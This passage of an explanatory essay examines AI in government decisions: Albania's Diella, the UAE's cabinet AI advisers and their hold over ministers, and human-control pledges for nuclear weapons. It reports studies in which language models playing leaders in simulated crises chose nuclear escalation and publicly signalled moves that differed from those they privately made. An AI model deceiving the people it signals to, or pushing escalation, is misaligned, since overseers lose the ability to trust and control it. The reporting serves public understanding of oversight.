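Rama announced Diella four months after a parliamentary election, so voters hadn't had a chance to approve or reject it. If a party proposed an AI minister in its manifesto at the next election and won, the objection that voters hadn't consented would be much weaker, provided that a later government could still reverse the decision. That requires keeping enough officials who know how to do the work without the software.

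Even voluntary rule by a machine might conflict with equality. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that democracy matters largely because it lets us live under political authority without being anyone's inferiors. A supporter of AI rule could use the same argument in its favor. When a contractor gets work because he knows the minister, citizens clearly have unequal standing. A machine has no social rank, so an honest one might treat citizens more equally than their own government does.

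It is a good reply to the claim that a machine would be our superior, but people decide what the machine is for, and they would have far more influence than everyone else. With Diella, they would include AKSHI's managers and perhaps engineers at two American companies. If parliament set the system's aims in public and could change them, the inequality would be smaller, and parliament would again be making most of the decisions.

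### How many people want AI to govern?

In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they favoured cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 75% in China and 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% of Americans were opposed.

These answers came before ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable AI system, so opinions may have changed a lot since. The question also didn't specify who would build or control the AI. Some of the support may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than confidence in AI. In the university's 2024 survey, which asked Europeans about narrower uses, 79% accepted AI for managing traffic, but 64% opposed using it for parole decisions.

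Voters have been much less keen when given the choice. Kayser-Bril recounts that a British candidate who promised to let software guide his positions won 99 of about 36,000 votes. In 2024, a man who wanted an AI to run the city of Cheyenne, Wyoming, won 327 of 11,500. Both were outsiders who would probably have lost anyway, so their results are weak evidence of how a major party would do with the same idea.

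## AI advisers in the United Arab Emirates cabinet

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, has given AI a lower title than Albania gave Diella, but quite possibly more influence. Since September 2026, its cabinet has had an AI system that analyses agenda items and recommends what to do about them. Ministers still have formal authority, but how much real authority they keep depends on details the government left out of its announcements. Most accounts of the system come from the government or WAM, the state news agency.

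### From one advisory member to 32 advisers

In June 2025 the UAE government said that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. In January 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said AI could inform decisions but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

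On 23 April 2026, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. WAM (2026) quotes him as saying that AI can now do this "without human intervention". He also said the government would assess ministers on how well and how fast they adopted the change.

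He didn't say how to measure half of government operations. Mohamed Roushdy, an information chief at a finance company, thinks the target is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists, but he is more doubtful about fully autonomous decisions in complex areas, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. In May the cabinet put each minister in charge of the team making the change in their ministry. WAM reports that these teams set targets and choose the indicators for assessing results, so ministers will have some say in how the government measures their success.

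On 2 September the cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. They estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. WAM says the recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources", but does not say who approves them. The system also follows up on decisions around the clock and, according to The National, links new subjects to past cabinet decisions.

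At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions, supported by AI agents and the Advisor, to keep work going and speed it up. This could mean that software drafts the texts and sends them to ministers to sign, or that decisions go out between meetings with hardly any human involvement. The Arabic wording in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026) doesn't make clear which.

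WAM reports that the government's strategy of 25 November also aims to cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50%, and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. Half of all operations, services and procedures are to move to models "supported by" AI agents, whereas in April the talk was of autonomous decision-making. WAM's Arabic service called the AI "self-executing and self-leading" in April, but by September the usual Arabic term was "assistant" AI. The government may have become more cautious, or it may only have chosen more reassuring words.

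### Who may reject a recommendation?

The September announcement did not specify who makes the final decision. Emirati specialists quoted by the newspaper Al Bayan insist that the Advisor will not replace human decisions, but they belong to a national experts programme, so they are hardly independent. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert interviewed by 24.ae, also says the final decision stays with people, who must check the inputs, weigh the political and ethical aspects, and answer for the result.

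Ministers can presumably refuse advice, but the announcement doesn't specify whether any minister can do so or only the prime minister, whether a refusal needs written reasons, or whether anyone records it. It also doesn't specify what happens if nobody responds. If the new system issued a decision unless someone objected by a deadline, the Advisor would have far more real authority than if every decision required a signature.

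Ministers also have a reason not to refuse too many recommendations, because doing so may make them look slow to adopt AI, which is one of the things the government is assessing. The government could correct for this by giving ministers credit for well-argued refusals.

### How advice becomes the decision

Advisers can shape a decision in at least four ways without ever making it. Imagine that the cabinet wants to reduce traffic in Dubai.

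The first is choosing what to compare. An adviser looking for best practice abroad would soon find the congestion charges in London, Stockholm and Singapore. Ministers might then spend an hour discussing three kinds of charge and never consider letting more people work from home. A search for proven policies also tends to miss good ideas that no government has tried.

The adviser's recommendation then becomes the default. If it proposes a charge of 10 dirhams, a minister who prefers 5 has to explain why, while nobody has to defend 10. Defaults influence people's choices even when they are easy to change. For example, many more employees join a pension scheme if their employer enrols them and lets them opt out than if they have to sign up.

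Summaries have a similar effect. Suppose three studies from northern Europe found that charges reduced traffic, and a fourth, from a city too hot for people to walk to the bus in summer, found that they didn't. "Most studies find that charges reduce traffic" would be an accurate summary, but it would leave out the study most relevant to Dubai.

Finally, someone has to carry out the decision. Mohammed Al Kutbi, one of the specialists in Al Bayan, expects AI agents to break a goal into tasks, track progress and identify when more action may be needed. But "reduce traffic by 10%" can become very different tasks, depending on whether the burden falls on lorries or commuters. And if the system that recommended the charge also reports on its success, it may count cars on the main road and miss those that have moved to side streets. Fama and Jensen found that organisations usually avoid letting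 whoever proposes a decision also monitor it.

Following up on decisions could also give ministers more control. Cabinets often lose track of what happens after a decision, and a minister who learns within a week that a project has stalled can act. Advice across ministries could help as well. Yasser Al Shehhi, another of the specialists, points out that a transport policy can affect the economy, the environment and society, effects that a transport ministry working alone might overlook.

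Human officials have always shaped decisions in these ways. The cabinet papers on Robodebt, for example, left out averaging. But officials in different ministries have different interests, so the finance ministry may well dispute the transport ministry's figures. A ministerial council in the UAE reviews proposals and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to WAM. The Advisor serves both bodies, so a mistake in its analysis could get past two reviews that look independent. Having 32 advisers would help if they reasoned differently and ministers could see where they disagreed, but they might share the same errors if they all ran on one model.

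### The probability that the adviser decides

Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a poorly informed superior accepts her subordinate's proposals, and it can also be used to calculate how often this happens. Let *E* be the probability that the leader learns what the options are worth, and *e* the probability that the adviser does.

1. With probability *E*, the leader is informed. She picks the option she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends.
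2. With probability 1 − *E*, she isn't. If the adviser is informed, she accepts his recommendation. The probability of both is (1 − *E*)*e*, and in these cases he effectively decides.
3. With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows enough, so nothing happens.

Now compare a leader who has time to study most files with one who is swamped and has a better adviser:

| | Leader decides | Adviser effectively decides | Nothing happens |
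|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.8 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.99 | 20% | 79% | 1% |

Both leaders have the same formal authority. Most of the difference in how many cases their advisers decide comes from the second leader's lack of time. If the first leader got the better adviser but kept her time, the adviser would decide 40% of cases. If she kept her old adviser but lost the time, the adviser would decide 64%.

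A better adviser can also reduce *E* indirectly, by giving the leader less reason to study the files. Suppose her favourite option is worth 100 to her and the adviser's favourite is worth 90 on average. If she doesn't study the file, she can expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 from the first adviser and 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 from the second, so studying it properly would gain her 28 with the first but only 11 with the second. A sensible leader would study fewer files with the second adviser, even if the number she received stayed the same.

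Time pressure has the same effect. In Aghion and Tirole's version of the model with a deadline, the leader checks a project less carefully when there is less time before it loses its value. The Emirati government wants to halve the time it takes to develop a strategy. If the saving comes from faster analysis, ministers could have more time to think, as Abdelnour hopes, but *E* will fall if it comes from ministers spending less time reading.

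### When following advice is no loss

A leader who decides less often may still get more of what she wants, depending on how closely the adviser's choices match her own. The figures below are the average value of the result to her, with her favourite option worth 100 and no action worth 0. They don't account for the time she spends.

| Value to her of the adviser's choice | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.8 | *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.99 |
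|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 95 |
| 50 | 76 | 60 |

The swamped leader does better than the leader with time if her adviser is well matched to her, because good options rarely go unused, but much worse if the adviser is badly matched. The two leaders do equally well when the adviser's choice is worth about 85 to the swamped leader.

Following the advice need not reduce her control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, if she set the goals and can change them, and the advice serves them. It is hard to find out how well the advice serves her goals. She could pick 20 of her 400 files at random and study them thoroughly before looking at the recommendations. If she would disagree with the adviser on a tenth of all files, she would have an 88% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

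The model assumes that knowledge is all or nothing and that the leader's knowledge doesn't depend on the adviser's. These assumptions may not hold for an AI adviser. A minister who has read only the Advisor's summary may feel well informed even though everything she knows came from the Advisor. Her *E* would then be much lower than she thinks.

It also assumes that an adviser who doesn't know the answer admits it, because a bad project would hurt him too. A bad project wouldn't hurt software in a comparable way, and language models often give wrong answers confidently. If the adviser in the first example always recommended something, the leader would approve guesses in the 8% of cases where nothing had happened.

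In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works less hard when he expects his superior to overrule him. Human officials in the UAE could likewise have less reason to research their own proposals if they expect the Advisor's view to prevail. Ministers would then gradually lose their best alternative source of advice.

### How could anyone measure "quality and accuracy"?

WAM's report of the November strategy gives no method for measuring the 90% improvement. If 80% of outputs are accurate today, a 90% increase in accuracy would bring that to 152%, which is impossible. The government may mean 90% fewer errors, so that 20 mistakes in every 100 outputs would fall to 2. But someone would still have to define a mistake, which is much easier for a passport renewal than for an energy strategy.

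What counts as quality depends on the aim. In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said the government judges its use of AI by whether it improves people's quality of life, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. That is a better aim than counting savings, but rents, wages and the weather also affect quality of life, so AI's effect is hard to isolate. Officials can measure speed with just a calendar, and they will probably concentrate on it if nobody has defined quality.

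Part of the Advisor's performance could be tested if it attached probabilities to its forecasts. If it gave each of 100 policies a 70% chance of meeting its target within two years, about 70 of them should do so. But this test would only cover policies the cabinet adopted. Nobody would see how the rejected options would have turned out, just as nobody in the bail studies could see what jailed defendants would have done if released.

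Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring who really decides by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. If ministers rejected only 1% of the Advisor's recommendations, the advice might be excellent, the ministers might be rubber-stamping it, or the developers might have tuned the Advisor to recommend what ministers already wanted. Asking ministers to record a provisional view first would help distinguish these explanations. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people try to win over. If lobbyists in Abu Dhabi begin to care more about getting their reports onto the list of approved sources than about meeting ministers, the Advisor has probably gained real authority.

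### A leader's own chatbot

Leaders elsewhere consult AI without any official system. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy, and drew much criticism. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, objects that general chatbots can sound convincing when they are completely wrong. He adds that European leaders who rely on them become dependent on American companies and may send sensitive discussions abroad. He wants governments to use specialised systems with verified data and clear audit trails. He has a commercial interest in this view because he runs a company that analyses policy with AI.

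The Emirati government has dealt with some of these objections. It wants at least 90% of its AI agent systems to run on secure government infrastructure. This would keep more cabinet papers in the country, but Gulf News reports that ministries will also be able to use commercial models on that infrastructure. Running a commercial model in an Emirati data centre doesn't change the values its developer trained into it, which is the limit Park describes.

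Kristersson's habit is less risky in another respect. He decides when to ask for a second opinion, and he presumably already has a view of his own, which should make him less likely to follow bad advice. The Advisor covers every subject, and a minister may well read its recommendation before any other view. But colleagues and voters can't tell what influenced the prime minister if he consults a chatbot privately, whereas a cabinet system can keep a full record.

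### What outsiders think

Nobody outside the government seems to have published a test of the Advisor, which is only three months old. Most independent comment concerns the wider plan. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in *Beware of Government by AI*, call that plan "reckless". They argue that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that long chains of automated steps make the cause hard to trace, and that people end up having to prove their innocence. They cite Robodebt and a Dutch system that wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. They also worry that other governments will feel pressure to copy the UAE.

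Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's examples are strong evidence against letting software decide who gets benefits, but they show less about advice to a cabinet. The two also wrote in April, before Al Olama said in October that no AI agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). He added that officials had ruled out agents for about 30% of services, where mistakes would be too serious. If officials apply the livelihood rule consistently, it excludes most of the cases Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear. That may be difficult, because one of the first agents works on tax audits, which can affect someone's livelihood.

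Aben Pagar, a risk consultant, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that Gulf governments' rules for AI are often stronger on paper than in daily practice. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* points to the country's lack of democratic checks and limited press freedom, which is a more basic problem. The Australian government gave up Robodebt's income averaging only after newspapers, charities and tribunal members had criticised it for years and two welfare recipients had gone to court. Even if Emirati ministers had excellent advice and full control of their system, the public would have few ways to find out or object if either failed.

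The government's main answer is a "control tower", which Al Olama described in October. Every federal AI agent must connect to it, and it logs what each agent does and how it reaches its decisions, for people and other AI systems to audit. This should make it easier to trace an agent's mistakes, but it won't show how long a minister spent on a recommendation before approving it. The ban on decisions about livelihoods has a similar gap, because it covers only what agents decide. The Advisor could recommend cutting a fuel subsidy that thousands of families depend on, and busy ministers could approve it unread without any agent breaking the rule.

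## Nuclear weapons: the pledge to keep humans in control

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. He correctly concluded that it was a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors. If he had passed the warning on, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation at once, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Out of the Loop* (2025).

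The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

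| Step | Early warning in 1983 | Perimeter, once switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Machine | Machine |
| Judging whether the signal is real | Petrov | Machine |
| Deciding who may order a launch | Soviet leaders | Machine, under rules set in advance |
| Ordering the launch | Soviet leaders | Official in the bunker |

A person still had to make the last decision in Perimeter, though it sounds like a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. That person would have had very little information beyond the machine's output.

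### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

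The promises differ in how much they cover. France and Britain promise human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, including some of the work done before a leader decides. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, is broader. It demands human control and oversight of the whole system of command, control and communications, meaning the sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons.

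The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. All the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against it, as Mennesson and Harjani report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. So governments that had promised to keep the final decision in human hands did not vote for a text that covered everything leading up to that decision. The resolution wouldn't have bound them anyway, because General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations.

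The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration that doesn't mention AI. The text, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. In one, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The others concern UN reform, petroleum and international courts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February, as Daily Sabah notes.

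Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met separately in Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Humans can also be involved in a decision without controlling it.

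According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains that the channel and an accompanying dialogue have no means of enforcement or verification. They might still reduce the chance that one country mistakes the other's accident for an attack.

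### Warning, assessment, options and time

The 2024 pledge would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace Petrov with software, because he only judged whether a warning was real and had no authority to use nuclear weapons. It would arguably have allowed Perimeter too, since a person in a bunker made the final decision. The British and French wording would probably rule out replacing Petrov, but only if judging a warning counts as "critical to informing" the decision.

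How far to trust a warning depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Imagine a system that detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on any given day is perhaps one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the daily chance might be one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. A president will probably act very differently if told "91%" rather than "1%", so whoever estimates the background risk has a great deal of real authority.

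The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to help assess the risk of an American first strike, but officials mostly fed it data that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. People still made all the decisions and remained in control of every weapon.

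AI could also improve warning systems. It can process far more data than a person under pressure, which might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks and give leaders more time to think. But engineers have very little real data on nuclear attacks to train these systems on.

The range of options a president is given also matters, as it does in cabinet advice. If software drew up the plans and every one involved a nuclear strike, the software would already have excluded the option of waiting by the time the president chose.

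A president may also have too little time to decide. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. Analysts need 8 minutes to confirm the warning, officials need 2 to reach the president, and an order to retaliate needs 10 to take effect before the missiles land. That leaves the president 10 minutes. If new missiles cut the flight time to 15 minutes, the other steps alone would take 5 minutes too long. AI that confirmed warnings in 2 minutes would leave her 1 minute. Her government could then truthfully say that a human makes the decision, but she would be in much the same position as the minister who has 18 seconds for each file.

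Two members of a US-China expert dialogue have proposed ways to fill some of these gaps. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. The victim of such an attack might have minutes to work out whether it was deliberate. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise they could use the same words to justify very different amounts of automation. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. The hotline would help only if calls were answered, and Chinese officials refused American calls on an existing line in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

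### Language models as leaders in a simulated crisis

If AI is going to assess crises and suggest options, what it tends to recommend matters. *AI Arms and Influence*, published by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in February 2026, reports a test in which language models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

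Each turn, the model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then made its own. To move, it publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, and the two didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe than intended, and the opponent never learned that it was an accident.

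Models did what they had signalled about 70% of the time. Claude did so reliably when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced once the crisis became more dangerous. Gemini matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of eight with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios. Still, a government that tested such a model only without time pressure could badly misjudge how it would advise in a real crisis.

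Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times, in about 7% of moves. When models pulled back, they only reduced the level of violence and never accommodated their opponent or withdrew.

Payne uses the figure of 95% for two different things. In 95% of games (20 of the 21), both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as putting forces on alert. He also writes that 95% of games saw "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached level 450 or higher on a scale that goes up to 1,000. Both figures count games, so neither means that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The second may also exaggerate how many games involved nuclear use, because the levels above 450 include threats of a strategic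 strike, which don't involve firing anything.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

The rules explain some of this. A side gained territory by choosing a more aggressive action than its opponent, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take big risks, and some scenarios warned the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. He replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain everything. This is a good reply to the claim that he simply told them to escalate, but it doesn't show how often any of them would escalate if the rules rewarded compromise.

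### A benchmark of 151 scenarios

In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues published a larger and much simpler test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation in a crisis. The others were about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from building them. The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every prompt to each of eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses.

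In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose whether to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

Part of the difference between this result and Payne's comes from what the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it at least once. A crisis gives leaders many chances to make the same mistake, so a low rate per answer may be less reassuring than it looks. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules of Payne's game and an opponent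 that kept escalating.

The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its runs on a certain question. An official who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation, and one who asks five times still has a 33% chance of never seeing it. Consistency doesn't imply caution, though, because Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

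The country being advised affected the models' answers more than added threats did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The differences between countries may reflect their actual nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and an adviser that ignored this would give poor advice.

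A model's behaviour in a crisis was also a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, yet refused to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers.

### Why nobody can mark the answers

Nuclear crises provide far less evidence than bail cases, because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and none has ever used one against another nuclear power. Threatening nuclear force might prevent a war in one crisis and start one in another, and, as with jailed defendants, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. Governments also disagree about how much risk of nuclear war to accept in defending an ally's territory. Jensen and colleagues therefore didn't assign correct answers to their scenarios, so a low score on their test isn't automatically better than a high one.

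They also had no human answers for comparison. Experts can disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would have needed a large and varied group of them. People playing war games can be very aggressive too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a war-game experiment by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), whose players included military officers and government officials. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had found a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

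Earlier tests of language models point in a similar direction to Payne's. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. These tests are now mostly useful as history because newer models have replaced the ones they used, and the models Payne and Jensen tested will be replaced too.

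Simulations may also not reveal how anyone would behave with real weapons. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the crisis of 1962, and that models may lack anything like it. But people in war games know that nobody will die, and models may also treat an obviously invented crisis as a game. Multiple-choice questions are even less like real advice, because they leave out private messages, talks with allies and requests for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time and mostly suggested combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them.

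Above all, neither study included a human leader. They show what some models recommend, but not whether a president would follow the recommendation, or whether reading it first would change the ideas she came up with herself.

### Why a leader might give up control on purpose

In a nuclear crisis, a leader may gain by giving up human control, for the same reason that a central bank may do better if a rule binds it.

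Suppose Russia invades Estonia, a member of NATO, and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. If NATO intervened anyway, carrying out the threat could bring nuclear retaliation, which would harm Russia far more than losing Estonia would. A Russian leader who was free to choose at that point would probably back down. NATO can work this out in advance, so it intervenes. The threat fails because the leader will still have a choice. If a machine would launch the weapon automatically, NATO could no longer count on the leader to back down.

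The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Leaders can limit their own choices less drastically by making threats in public, so that backing down would be humiliating, by putting their forces on high alert, or by letting junior officers decide when to fire. But in each case somebody can still decide not to launch.

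The threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. Suppose the British government values defending Estonia at 10 if no nuclear weapon lands on Britain and at −190 if one does, and values giving way at 0. If the chance of a strike is *p*, the expected value of defending Estonia is 10(1 − *p*) − 190*p*, or 10 − 200*p*. Britain should therefore defend Estonia if it thinks the chance is below 5% and give way if it thinks the chance is higher. If automation raised its estimate from 4% to 6%, that would be enough to make it give way.

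This works only if the other side knows about the machine. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can hardly have been a threat of this kind. It had a more defensive use, because a leader who is sure that his country will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch in a hurry when a warning may be false. Two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated system because new missiles leave so little time to respond. Very few experts agree with them.

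### Do automated threats work on members of parliament?

No government is known to have made an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. The surveys described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat from him to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that Russia had already switched on an AI system that would launch automatically.

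The first survey, of 800 members of the public in 2023, supported the theory. People who read about the automated threat rated nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely, and an accidental launch 13 points more likely, than people who read that Putin would decide did. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20% compared with 11%).

A second survey of about 1,060 people left out the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer made a statistically significant difference to whether they would cross the line. The wording of the first survey may therefore explain part of its result.

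In the third survey, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) each read both versions of the threat. They thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether Putin decided (38.5%) or the machine did (39.1%). Yet they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing his red line when the threat was automated. They didn't think automation made an accident significantly more likely.

This combination is odd because, in theory, automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs might also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The survey doesn't directly support either explanation. Nine points is also only about ten or eleven MPs, and people answering a questionnaire aren't under pressure from a real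 crisis or from their party leaders.

The experiment suggests that automating a threat might give a state some extra leverage over its opponents, but making the threat explicit seems to matter more. Among the MPs, an explicit threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 4 points compared with the vague warning, whether or not the threat was automated. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to support a significant increase in military spending, which would hurt Russia in the long run.

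### What the leader would be risking

Schwartz and Horowitz think states should not build such systems, mainly because they could fail. The machine in their scenario would launch at the first sign of NATO aircraft, so a radar that mistook an airliner for a bomber could start a nuclear war. A system with a 1% chance of launching by mistake each year would have a 26% chance of doing so within 30 years. A government could reduce the risk by switching the system on only in a crisis. But aircraft and missiles move around most during a crisis, and false alarms are most believable then.

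Speed makes errors harder to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war between two others, could also hack an automated nuclear system. Disconnecting it from the internet wouldn't be enough, since the United States and Israel sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility that was disconnected.

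Keeping a person in the system helps only if that person is willing to disbelieve its warnings. Because of automation bias, the next officer in Petrov's position may trust the machine, particularly if it has been right for years. The bail studies found the opposite problem. Judges overruled the software too often and usually made things worse. Petrov's success is only one case, although other false alarms in the Cold War also ended without a launch. But the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences here. An officer who believes a false warning may help start a war that nobody intended, while one who dismisses a real warning may delay retaliation, which a country with submarines at sea can still carry out later.

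A leader who automates a threat therefore gives up the control that the first leader to discover a mistake would want back. A central bank can abandon its rule in an emergency and repair some of the damage. A nuclear-armed leader could sensibly install a secret off switch, but the threat would then work only if the enemy didn't find out about the switch.

He might also claim to have an automated system when he has none. In a later article, which Fakti.bg summarises, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that uncertainty about whether the system exists could be enough to make an opponent back down. They recommend a binding international ban on automated launches, and want states to make their forces better able to survive a first strike so that fewer leaders feel they need a system like Perimeter. The ban would be difficult to verify, because missiles look the same from outside whether a president or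 a computer controls their launch.

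## The Cuban missile crisis: how far routines decided for the leaders

In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October, and President John Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He spent six days discussing what to do, then announced a naval blockade of the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

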